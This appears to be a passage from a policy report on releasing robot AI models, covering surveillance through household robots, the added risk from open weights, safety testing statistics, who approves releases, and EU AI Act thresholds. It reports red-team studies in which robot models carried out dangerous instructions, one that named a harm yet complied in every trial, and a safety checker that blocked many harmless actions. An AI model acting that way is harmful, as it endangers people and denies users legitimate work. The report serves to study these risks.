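A household robot carries cameras and microphones from room to room, so its manufacturer or someone else could use it to watch people who would never have put a camera in their bedroom. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that Unitree's G1 sent sensor and status data to two outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator, which they consider a breach of European data protection law. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells security for robots and so benefits when people worry about this. But a more detailed account, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), reproduces part of what the robot sent, so other researchers can check the finding.

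The person watching through the robot may also be someone in the home. A research team tested how robots controlled by language models responded to harmful requests in everyday settings, such as helping an older person at home. The team based the tasks partly on FBI reports of people using tracking tags and hidden cameras to stalk others, according to Lindahl (2025). An abusive partner who owns the robot doesn't need to hack it, and may only need to be able to open its app.

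The main obstacle is therefore access to the home, which an open model doesn't provide. Models such as Isaac 0.5 can answer questions about a video, so an open model could help someone search the footage afterwards, but many general AI models can do that too.

Open weights can even reduce this risk, because the robot's pictures can stay in the house instead of going to a developer's servers. That protects the family only if the robot's other software, unlike the G1's, doesn't send data elsewhere.

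### One person, one household robot

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Expected harm is roughly the number of people who try to cause harm, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage each success does. Marginal risk is how much the release increases that total. A dangerous model may add little risk if people who want to do harm already have an equally good way to do it.

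Take someone who wants to use a household robot to injure another person.

Anyone who wants to misuse a downloaded model first needs a robot that can run it, which rules out robots like 1X's NEO. Robots that owners can program may cost more, and free weights don't lower their price.

The next problem is getting control of the machine, which used to take a robotics engineer. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, split eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other.

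Less than a year later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer Claude do most of the programming alone, with a researcher only plugging in the laptop and approving its commands. It finished four tasks, such as connecting to the robot's camera and detecting the ball, in under 10 minutes. The human teams had needed 181 and 361 minutes. Claude still couldn't nudge the ball back to the start with any precision, but it removed much of the need for skill. Claude is a closed model that was not designed for robots, so withholding the weights of a VLA would not bring that need back.

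Someone who wanted to make a robot do harm could use a model that anyone can already download. They would need to record hours of examples on that robot and fine-tune the model on them, and it would probably still fail often. After fine-tuning, π0 completed dangerous tasks about 40 percent of the time on an arm fixed in a laboratory, with the objects in roughly the same place each time. A robot that had to walk through a cluttered flat first would do worse.

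Controlling a robot remotely is easier than using a VLA. The operator watches through the robot's cameras, corrects mistakes as they happen and needs no training data. 1X uses remote control when its NEO robot can't do a chore. Ilie and colleagues note that a person steering the robot may still do better than an AI model at some tasks. A drone also needs no VLA and can reach places a household robot can't, and someone who lives with the victim may not need a machine.

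A stronger open model would improve the robot's chances, but from a low level. Runway reports that Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2 percent of 1,200 attempts on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark, compared with 28.0 percent for π0.5. If a plan needed three tasks of that difficulty in a row, and failures were independent, π0.5 would complete it about 2 percent of the time (0.28³) and Praxis-1 about 10 percent (0.462³). Even with that large relative improvement, remote control would still be the better choice.

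The size of the increase also depends on what was available before. FLUX 3 Action, the next model in Runway's table, scored 42.9 percent, which gives about 8 percent for the same three tasks. For someone who already had that model, Praxis-1 would add only two percentage points. Each developer in a series of releases could truthfully say that its own model added very little, even if the whole series added a lot. A fair test should therefore also compare what people can do with a new model with what they could do a year or two earlier.

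Open access would add more potential harm if a downloaded model could work reliably and unattended on a robot it wasn't trained on. Remote control requires a person's attention for each robot, but such a model could run twenty robots at once, or act hours after the person had left, so the number of attempts and the possible damage would grow. To complete three tasks in a row 90 percent of the time, the model would have to succeed at each one about 97 percent of the time.

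No open model discussed here is close to that in unfamiliar settings, but adapting a model to a new robot is getting easier. Google DeepMind tested both versions of its on-device VLA on the SO101, a cheap hobby arm that was new to them. With more recordings for each task, the newer version's success rate rose from 6.7 to 53.3 percent, while the older version's rose from zero to only 6.7 percent. That model isn't open, but if an open one could be adapted to new robots much faster than this, people would have one less reason to prefer remote control.

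Cheaper robots would also add to the risk. If most homes had a strong humanoid robot that its owner could program, a malicious person would no longer have to buy one, and hacking other people's robots would become more worthwhile.

### What a developer can undo

Suppose a developer learns that its model sometimes puts books on lit burners. If robots use the model through an API, the developer can return every customer to an older version at once or shut the service down. But a shutdown could also cause accidents. A robot that stops receiving commands while holding a pan of hot oil needs a way to put the pan down safely, and the VLA that dropped its bottle shows that stopping safely is a separate skill.

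A company that sells finished robots can send an update to all of them, although any that are offline will keep the old version. If an update isn't enough, the company can recall the robots. A regulator can also take them out of use, as California did with Cruise's driverless cars.

Unitree's response to Laflamme shows how much easier it is to fix a server than a robot. In July 2026 the company fixed a fault in its cloud service that had let anyone with an account get the security key for someone else's G1. The fix closed that route into every robot at once, except to intruders who already had a key.

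The faults on the robots themselves needed new firmware, the software built into the machine. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* reports that Unitree released initial updates. But SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* says nobody had publicly confirmed a fixed version by 27 August, and Хакер couldn't establish which versions, if any, contained the fixes, so G1 owners had no clear way to know whether an update had fixed the faults.

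A developer that gives a model only to trusted testers knows whom to contact if a problem emerges. It can ask each tester to delete the model or install a new version, and can refuse future models to anyone who ignores the request.

A developer that has published weights can warn people and post a corrected model, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that the correction helps only those who choose to adopt it. A repair to π0.5, for example, would not change the hundreds of versions that users have fine-tuned. Each owner would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model or find another fix.

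A robot model can cause physical harm only through a robot. A company that has built its product on open weights can update or recall its own machines, even though the model's original developer can't. Updates and recalls don't cover home-made robots or owners who don't want the fix, such as someone who has adapted a model to hurt another person.

### The safety case for open weights

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders can find and fix dangers that a developer has missed or would prefer not to discuss. Chen and colleagues, for example, measured how often π0 completed dangerous tasks, then trained it again with an equal number of examples in which the robot started to respond to a dangerous instruction and then returned to a safe position. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell from 198 in 500 trials to 2, while success on the harmless tasks barely changed, at 47.4 percent. Because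 the weights were public, the team needed no one's permission to run the tests, attempt a repair or publish the results.

In simulation, most of the failures that remained after the repair came from pairs of tasks that looked almost the same, which suggests the model had partly learned to recognise certain scenes rather than the danger itself. The team also tried leaving the VLA unchanged and having a separate model check its actions. That model caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the cases in which the robot would destroy or throw away someone's property. It also blocked a third of the harmless actions in the fire category, and a household whose robot wouldn't cook might well switch the checker off.

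Outsiders can test a closed model too, if its developer lets them use it. Sun and colleagues found failures in seven closed models without having the weights. They couldn't retrain the models to show that a particular fix worked, so that was left to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders can't even test Figure's Helix. Most of the safety benefit of testing therefore comes from letting outsiders use a model, and only some of it requires letting them download the weights.

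Being able to inspect weights is a weaker argument for releasing them than being able to test the model. Someone who opens a file of weights sees billions of numbers and can't tell from reading them why the robot put the book on the burner. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) agree that open weights allow more open research and testing, but they list 16 unsolved technical problems and find little research on safety tools for such models. They argue that developers also need to be open about their methods and evaluations. This matters especially for robots, since most developers who publish weights don't release the training recordings. An investigator can measure how often π0.5 makes a mistake but can't search all the recordings for its cause.

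The argument against depending on one supplier is stronger for robots than for chatbots. If a care home's robots all use one company's API and the company closes, the robots stop lifting and carrying that day. With open weights, the care home could keep them running and pay another firm to maintain the model. But it would also have to find and install fixes, which the original supplier used to do. Many customers would probably do that badly, as people often do with software updates at home.

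Restricted access could in principle prevent accidents better than open weights. A developer could let independent laboratories fine-tune its hosted model, as Physical Intelligence already does for customers, and let them publish whatever they found. If a laboratory produced a fix as effective as the one for π0, the developer could give it to every customer. This would work only if the developer gave access to critics as well as customers and acted on the problems they reported. If Gruendel's claims against Figure are true, even the company's head of product safety struggled to get safety concerns heard.

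Restricting a model protects people from deliberate harm only while that model is much better than the alternatives. One alternative is remote control, which currently beats every open model, so publishing another VLA of today's standard adds little risk and gives researchers something they can test and repair. Publishing a model that could run many unfamiliar robots without supervision would add more risk. Its developer would have good reason to start with an API or a few trusted testers, because it couldn't take the weights back once they were published. If the fears turned out to be exaggerated, it could still publish them a year later.

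## Who decides inside a company, and what can tests tell them?

Google names several internal teams that work on the safety of its models, but its July 2026 announcement doesn't make clear whether any of them can stop a release. Whoever decides on a release has to rely on tests that find common failures but often miss rare ones. A robot can get through hundreds of trials without hitting anyone and still be too dangerous for a company that plans to run thousands of robots.

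### Who can stop a release?

Google DeepMind (2025) mentioned its Responsibility & Safety Council in the Gemini Robotics 1.5 announcement, in a passage on how it develops robots responsibly. In the Gemini Robotics 2 announcement, Parada thanks the council along with Google's legal, policy and responsible-development teams. She doesn't describe the council's powers, which may include blocking a launch or may be limited to advising the managers who decide.

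Google has published a little more about the work that comes before the decision. Google DeepMind says its safety, security and responsibility teams took part in developing the on-device VLA. It considers its earlier impact assessment and risk analysis still relevant to the planner, ER 2, and refers readers to the technical report on the previous generation, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). Reusing that work makes sense where the risks are the same, but ER 2 can also coordinate several robots, which adds risks such as two machines reaching for the same pan.

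The best available account of who decides at Figure is a lawsuit by Gruendel, its former head of product safety, which gives only his side. If executives did weaken his safety plan and then fire him, they had the final say and the head of safety had no veto. OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly explained why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but may not have made that decision.

Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA and Generalist have explained their releases mostly by citing research, hardware and customers. Those explanations don't identify who approved a release or could have refused it. Neither does Runway's announcement of Praxis-1, which reports how often the model completes tasks but doesn't mention safety tests.

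It matters who has a veto because test results alone rarely settle whether to release a model. Suppose a robot passes 290 of 300 safety trials. The manager in charge of the launch, who may have a customer waiting, can argue that the ten failures were minor and that a fix is on the way. A reviewer with a veto can insist that the fix be tested first, while one who only gives advice has to persuade the manager to wait.

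*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots directed by general AI models, recommends setting the pass mark before testing claims about how much work a robot can do by itself. The company would fix the starting conditions, the help people may give and the evidence that counts as success, and only then run the robot. The same rule would suit a release decision. It would shorten arguments over the results, since a failure is much harder to call minor if everyone agreed beforehand that it would count.

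### What do safety tests measure?

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard has to pass through every slice to cause an accident. The company divides its tests similarly. Some check whether a model understands danger, others check how the robot moves, and the newest check whether a planner keeps the rest of the system under control.

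Semantic safety means recognising that an instruction or a scene is dangerous. Testing dangerous instructions on real robots could hurt someone, so Google began with written questions and pictures. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version of the company's ASIMOV benchmark. Google then scored its own models on how well they agreed with people's judgements of what was safe, and *Gemini Robotics* (2025) described the results as "some initial assurances".

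ASIMOV-2.0 followed in September 2025 and has three parts. The Injury part draws on real injury reports, including one about a three-year-old boy who had taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to judge the risk, its severity and whether a proposed action would make things better or worse. The Constraints part gives the model a particular robot's limits, such as how far it can reach or how much force it may use, and checks whether the model respects them. The Video part uses clips made with Google's video generator, and the model has to say when someone would need to step in. In one of Google's examples, a child is near an electrical outlet, and the model identifies the risk of a shock and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

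According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they go into use, every major model broke the constraints at least 30 percent of the time when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so the figure is an outdated guide to current models. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

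A model can score well on questions about harm and still behave badly. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), one model named the harm every time someone asked about it, but didn't refuse in any of 15 trials when it controlled a robot arm.

Physical safety tests cover collisions, force and distance from people. In many simulations, the world stands still while the AI model computes its next action, so a test can miss collisions that could happen in a real kitchen. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a simulated test called RT-Safe, in which eight models steered a robot along difficult routes. When the simulated world kept moving while the models computed, collisions rose 12.3-fold and the share of routes completed safely fell from 19.8 to 0.7 percent. The models still finished about as many routes as before, so a team that counted only finished routes would have missed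 the increase in collisions.

A robot's safety around people depends on details such as how it detects them and how it restarts after stopping. In Google's tests, ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and started it again once the area was clear. Google had warned that the previous generation's detection of people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so nobody should rely on it as the only protection. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) is more cautious. It uses a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the work area, and after any stop the robot stays still until a person resets it. ER 2 restarts the robot automatically, so the robot might move again if ER 2 no longer detected someone kneeling behind a box.

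*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) presents a benchmark for planners that direct humanoids near people. The planner receives a set of rules once, at the start, so the benchmark can show whether it still follows them much later. The rules require the robot to slow down as a person approaches, stop at a minimum distance, stay inside a boundary and stop if the camera disconnects. Ordinary software can enforce each of these from a measurement, without any AI. A rule such as "do not hand the tool blade-first" needs a model that understands the scene, because a distance sensor can't recognise a blade.

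The third subject, orchestration, concerns the planner's control over the VLA. Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 to test whether the planner directs the VLA safely. The benchmark covers four abilities:

- refusing to send the VLA an unsafe step
- watching the surroundings and deciding whether to stop or carry on
- judging whether the robot can do the task at all, given how far it reaches and how much it can lift
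- asking a person when it is unsure.

Google gives its results for these abilities in a separate safety report. In the launch post, Hansen and Xu describe the benchmark but compare ER 2 with other companies' models only on following safety instructions and noticing people. Because Google designed the benchmark, a high score can't be treated as independent evidence until an outside laboratory repeats the test.

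A single score would also be easy to misread, because a planner that refused everything would never send an unsafe step but would be useless. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore recommends separate figures for refusals, tasks completed safely, serious violations and needless refusals. It also advises against relying only on another AI model to score the results. In one study it cites, an AI judge missed nearly 83 percent of unsafe runs, either by calling them safe or by identifying the wrong step.

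A planner can't supervise a task safely unless it can track the task's progress, and Google does give figures for this. ER 2 picked the correct stage of progress, out of five, for 57.4 percent of video frames. It was much better at finding the moment when something important happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is impressive for a model watching video, but stopping a second late could make a cup overflow.

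### Two model cards

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, test results and possible failures. Google published cards for ER 2 and On-Device 2 on the same day, and their differences matter to anyone who builds a robot with these models.

| | ER 2 (planner) | On-Device 2 (VLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests mentioned | Following safety instructions, monitoring people, harmful content | Collision rates, quality of movement and unfamiliar situations, on particular robots |
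| Safety figures in the card | None; refers to the launch post and the safety report | None |
| What Google excludes | Safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transport | Risks from mobile robots and whole-body control |
| Advice to users | Use discretion in commercial and public places | Add a planner, a low-level controller and hardware safety functions |

Google's exclusion for ER 2 covers any area where safety protocols are vital and a fault could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. A robot that carries dishes can damage property, so a strict reading might exclude most kitchens. The wording seems designed mainly to make the customer responsible for such uses, and it doesn't help a robot maker work out which ones Google has tested.

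The exclusion for On-Device 2 is more informative because Google bases it on its tests. Google evaluated the model mostly on two-armed robots that stand in one place, so it treats the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control as out of scope. Those risks could well be larger. An arm bolted to a table can usually stop by holding still or cutting the power, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore defines the safe state as standing still and balanced. A robot on wheels can also reach people who were in another room when the task began. A trusted tester who ran the model on a mobile robot would have to test for these risks without help from Google's results.

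The new card is more specific about movement than the one for the first on-device model. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) listed mistakes, bias and misuse as the main risks, without naming any physical measurements. The 2026 card names collision rates but no longer lists misuse. Neither card gives a safety figure. Trusted testers may get figures privately, but the 2026 card doesn't state how many collisions Google counted or in how many trials.

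### Why a result may not carry over to another robot

Suppose a developer tests a VLA on a small arm and finds that it never hits the shelf. A customer then fine-tunes the model for a Franka Panda, a larger arm. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* uses this change of arm as an example of why the robot needs new collision checks. Even if the gripper follows the same path, the larger arm's longer links sweep through different space, and its elbow may hit a cupboard that the small arm never came near.

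Collisions can also become more serious. The energy of a moving arm is proportional to its mass and to the square of its speed, so an arm with four times the moving mass, travelling twice as fast, carries 16 times the energy. The same mistake by the same model could cause a harmless bump in the first test and break a wrist in the second.

A customer who fine-tunes a model for a different robot changes the model as well as the body. Suppose the base model has learned to stop when a hand enters the picture, but the customer's 200 recordings contain no hands. Training the model to copy those recordings does nothing to maintain the habit of stopping. The model may keep it, but the customer can't assume so. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites research in which edits to language models introduced false information and bias while general test scores barely moved, and concludes that a robot needs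 new safety tests after every model update.

Google's own results differ a lot between robots. After adaptation, On-Device 2 reached a success rate of 53.3 percent on the SO101 hobby arm and 75.6 percent on a robot from Dexmate. Differences in the tasks may explain part of that gap, but the Dexmate result alone would still have been a poor guide to performance on the SO101. Google tells people who join its waiting list that it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for using the models safely.

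A developer that releases only a base model can't test the robots people will build with it. No test of the original π0.5, for example, covers the hundreds of versions that users have fine-tuned. But the developer can do its own fine-tuning for several very different robots and publish the worst result along with the best. It can also release the test scenes and scoring code so that each robot maker can repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

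The developer should also record exactly what it tested. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a "harness card" that would list the model version, the software around it, the robot, the cameras, the number of runs and how often a person stepped in. A robot maker could then at least see that its own machine has a different camera or a faster arm. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, as Physical Intelligence does, could do more because it holds every fine-tuned version. It could run each one through the same simulated tests before the customer's robot uses it, although it still would not have that robot to test on.

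### How much do 300 clean trials prove?

Suppose a company tests a household robot on 300 tasks and sees no serious collision. If the trials are independent and the true chance of a serious collision in each one is *p*, the chance of getting through all 300 without a serious collision is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A robot with a 1 percent chance of a serious collision per task would therefore still pass the whole test about 5 percent of the time.

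Statisticians call this 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound. The real rate may be far lower, even close to zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that. If customers' robots did 1,000 tasks a day between them, a rate of 1 percent would mean 10 serious collisions a day.

For a test without any collisions, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To lower it to 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a collision. At two minutes each, these would take one robot nearly 14 months of running day and night, or 20 robots about three weeks. A robot with a serious collision rate equal to that bound would still have one every 100 days on average, at 1,000 tasks a day.

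The same arithmetic applies to success rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials put the lower bound on the true success rate at only 83.2 percent. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real-world runs.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, and robot trials often aren't. *Physical AI* notes that they may share a set-up or an operator, or follow one another without a break. If a company runs all 300 trials in one test kitchen with the same ten cups, it learns a lot about that kitchen but little about others. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many different objects the robot tried, not on how many times it tried them.

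Figure's test of Helix 2.5 is better than most in this respect because it took place in 30 homes. The success rate was 56 percent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way if the 420 attempts are treated as independent. It is a less precise estimate for homes in general, because the test covered only 30, all in one area. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds that Figure counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. This rule is strict and sensible, but it groups attempts in which someone had to stop the robot with attempts in which the robot folded a towel badly. The total of 183 failures therefore doesn't show how many were dangerous, which is what a person deciding on a release would most want to know.

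Simulation lets developers run more trials. *X2Real* (2026) notes that the number of robots and test rooms limits real-world tests, and that differences in hardware make them hard for another laboratory to repeat. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google uses a video model as the simulator, generating what the robot would see as it moves. This suits dangerous scenes particularly well because the tests put nobody at risk.

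However, simulators are never quite right, and a model that is safe in simulation may not be safe in a house. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) partly addresses this by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones to narrow the estimated range of the robot's true performance. This should work well for ordinary success rates. It is less likely to help with rare accidents, because a few real trials will probably include none, leaving the company nothing to check the simulated accidents against.

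### Is Praxis-1 better than its nearest rival?

Companies also use tests to claim that their model is the best. In Runway's table for RoboLab-120, Praxis-1 succeeded 46.2 percent of the time, just ahead of FLUX 3 Action at 42.9 percent. If each model had 1,200 attempts, Praxis-1 succeeded about 554 times and FLUX 3 Action about 515 times.

Chance alone could produce that gap of 3.3 percentage points. If the attempts are independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 1.4 points for each score and 2.0 points for the difference between them. Two equally good models would then differ by at least 3.3 points about one time in ten, so the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. At that level, the results are compatible with Praxis-1 being anywhere from 0.7 points worse to 7.3 points better.

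Runway would need about 3,600 trials per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3.3 points. Larger differences require far fewer trials. *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 per model to distinguish a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one. Praxis-1's 18-point lead over π0.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

The attempts aren't fully independent either. *RoboLab* (2026) describes a benchmark of 120 tasks, so 1,200 attempts come to ten per task. If a model nearly always puts a mug on a tray and nearly always fails to stack bowls, we would learn little more about how it would do on new tasks from ten attempts at each than from two or three. Both models faced the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would remove some of the noise, but Runway's announcement gives only the totals.

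Runway also chose which rivals to list. It claims only that Praxis-1 is the best world action model on the leaderboard and beats every open-weight VLA, so a closed VLA could still do better. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that the best policy on the leaderboard scored 51.0 percent. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, scored 66.3 percent when it set the robot's movements directly and 74.8 percent when it worked as an agent in a longer session.

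Those last two scores should be read with caution because the test conditions may differ. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, reported success rates for Astra range from 22 to 85 percent, depending on the software around it and the rules of the test. The two scores still matter for a release decision, because a company that wants to know how much its model adds to what people can already do should compare it with the strongest system they can get. For RoboLab-120, that may be a general model rather than another robot model.

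None of these percentages measures safety. A robot that knocks over a glass while putting a mug on a tray may still complete the task.

### What only use can show

Tests before a release are most useful when they find a failure. If a robot hands a knife to a baby in even one trial, the company knows this can happen and can hold the model back until it has a fix. A few hundred trials without a serious failure can also rule out a serious failure rate above about one in a hundred tasks, for that robot in those conditions. For most household accidents, a rate of one in a hundred would still be far too high.

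Robots in use can supply the missing numbers quickly. If each of the about 740 robots that Figure had running in June 2026 did 50 tasks a day, together they would pass 300,000 tasks in just over eight days. Robotaxis already work on this scale, with hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in restricted areas, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*. The paper predicts that other robots will spread in the same way, with each area of use growing only as evidence of safety builds up.

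Robots in use also meet situations that no test designer thought of, such as a dog stealing a towel or an owner taping over a sensor because it kept stopping the machine.

To learn from all this, the company has to count tasks as well as accidents. Ten collisions in 10,000 tasks would be alarming, while ten in 10 million might be better than a person could manage. The company also has to count the times someone stepped in. If a remote operator stops the arm just before it hits a child and nobody records it, a closely supervised robot will look safer than the same robot working alone. Partly for this reason, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends making the number of human interventions per task a standard measure. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so a company that records them can spot problems earlier.

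Each time a developer updates a model, the tasks completed by earlier versions become weaker evidence about its safety. If a fleet completes 300,000 tasks without a serious collision but uses ten versions of the model along the way, each version has done only about 30,000 tasks. The upper bound on each version's serious collision rate is then 1 in 10,000 tasks instead of 1 in 100,000, and the newest version may have done hardly any tasks. The earlier record is still useful if the changes were small, but a company that updates its model every week will always have the least evidence about the version its customers are using.

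Monitored use also exposes people to the risk that the company is trying to measure, so it makes sense to begin where a failure does little damage, with slow arms, light loads and someone next to the stop button, before moving on to family kitchens. A company that sells finished robots or rents out access can expand use in this way and reduce it again if the results are bad. Runway had a more limited chance to do this with Praxis-1, when three partners ran the model on their own robots before the public release, and it could have asked all three for complete logs. Now that anyone can download the weights, Runway depends on what users choose to report, and it can't know how many tasks the robots attempted for each report it receives.

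## Which laws, standards and promises limit the choice?

Few rules govern whether a developer may publish a robot model's weights, rent the model out or keep it private. The European Union has the most detailed AI laws, but for robots they apply mainly to the company that sells the machine, whether it built, rented or downloaded the model. American state laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained on a far larger scale than a typical VLA. Companies have also made promises about weapons, severe risks and outside audits, but outsiders can rarely enforce them.

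### When a robot model counts as general-purpose AI

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the products that contain them. The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many products. The provider is the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or paid. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

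The summary would probably trouble robot companies most, because they would have to describe their recordings, which even companies that publish weights tend to keep private. They wouldn't have to release the recordings themselves.

The Act's definition is too vague to apply directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

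For many models, a developer can estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text, images or movements) in the training data. The 6 is there because processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

Training a hypothetical VLA with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens would take 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²², operations. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings would supply 1 trillion tokens if each second came to about 2,800 tokens.

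| Threshold | Operations | The imaginary VLA as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft test for general-purpose AI | 10²² | 420% |
| Commission's final test | 10²³ | 42% |
| EU presumption of "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 0.42% |
| California and New York laws on frontier models | 10²⁶ | 0.042% |

The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission raised its threshold tenfold between the draft and the final version. Under the draft, this VLA would easily have met the computing part of the test.

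However, few developers train a VLA from scratch. If this one started as a language model of the same size that another company had trained on 15 trillion tokens, that earlier training took 6.3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times as many as the robot training. The total is about 6.7 × 10²³, well over the Commission's threshold.

It isn't clear whether a developer that starts from another company's model must add that company's training computation to its own. The European Commission says that a model's "cumulative" total includes the training of any existing weights it started from, but it uses that total for the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. For the lower threshold, it counts the computation that directly updated the model's parameters, and doesn't say whether this includes another company's earlier updates.

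The answer could matter for π0.7, which Physical Intelligence built from the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Google trained that version on 4 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. By the same formula, this training took about 9.6 × 10²² floating-point operations, just under the threshold, so even a modest amount of robot training would push the combined total over it.

Under a separate rule, developers who adapt someone else's general-purpose model become the provider of the new version only if their own training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The imaginary VLA's robot training used less than 7 percent, so its developer would not take on a provider's duties. Even above a third, the duties would cover only the changes, such as the new training data.

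If the developer doesn't know how much computing went into the original model and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which the imaginary VLA would exceed. A developer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to start from a model whose size and amount of training data are public.

Google is in a different position because it adapts its own models. However a provider changes its model after the main training run, the Commission treats the result as the same model. Google DeepMind built the planner ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ER 2 still outputs text, so it almost certainly comes under the general-purpose rules as a version of Gemini, even though Google sells it for robots.

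### Motor commands, words and video

A VLA that outputs only motor commands fails the second part of the Commission's test, however much computing was used to train it. The Commission says that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only play chess, and neither is one that only models the weather or physical systems. None of its examples is a robot model, but a VLA that can't produce text or images seems closer to the chess model than to a chatbot.

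Several robot models produce more than movement. Isaac 0.5, which has 36 billion parameters, also answers questions about videos. If a model of that size used all its parameters for every token, its training would pass 10²³ operations after about 460 billion tokens. World action models predict video, and one that does so from a written instruction could count as a text-to-video model. Runway's Praxis-1 might therefore come under rules that don't apply to the published version of π0.5, which outputs only movement.

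The test is only a guide, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A lawyer could argue that folding shirts, packing boxes and making coffee are a "wide range of distinct tasks", even if the model generates no text. That argument is fairly weak for a model that needs fine-tuning for each job. It would be much stronger for one that could do all three in an unfamiliar house without fine-tuning.

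The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects lawsuits over which models count as general-purpose.

### What a free release changes under the AI Act

Under the guidelines, a developer puts a model on the market whether it offers the model as a download, provides it through an API or builds it into its own product. Choosing an API over a download therefore doesn't avoid the general-purpose rules. If Helix counted as general-purpose AI, Figure would have to meet the rules as soon as it sold a robot running Helix in the EU, even though nobody could buy the model separately.

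Developers avoid these rules if they keep the model in the laboratory for research, but the rules may still apply if they use it internally and a service to other people depends on it. A retailer whose robots use its own general-purpose model to pack customers' orders might therefore be a provider without having released anything.

A provider that publishes a model under a free licence does not have to keep technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing the weights reveals little about the training data.

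The European Commission counts a model as free only if anyone can obtain it, use it, alter it and pass it on without paying. Apache 2.0 meets this standard, but a research-only licence, like the one NVIDIA used for its GR00T weights in 2025, does not. Nor does a licence that is free for universities but charges companies. Runway sells help with Praxis-1, but users can run the model without it, so the exemption probably still applies. A developer may also forbid especially dangerous uses, as long as the limits are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

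The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Providers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, but it can also designate a smaller model. The imaginary VLA would need about 240 times as much training compute to reach that threshold, so for now these duties mainly affect companies that turn their largest general models into robot planners.

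The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether a VLA counts as a general-purpose AI model. If the π models counted, π0 would have until August 2027, but the open release of π0.5, in September 2025, would not.

American and Chinese developers can also state clearly that nobody may distribute or use the model in the EU. If a robot maker then built the model into a product and sold it there anyway, the robot maker would become the model's provider and would have to summarise training data that it had probably never seen.

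### The American thresholds

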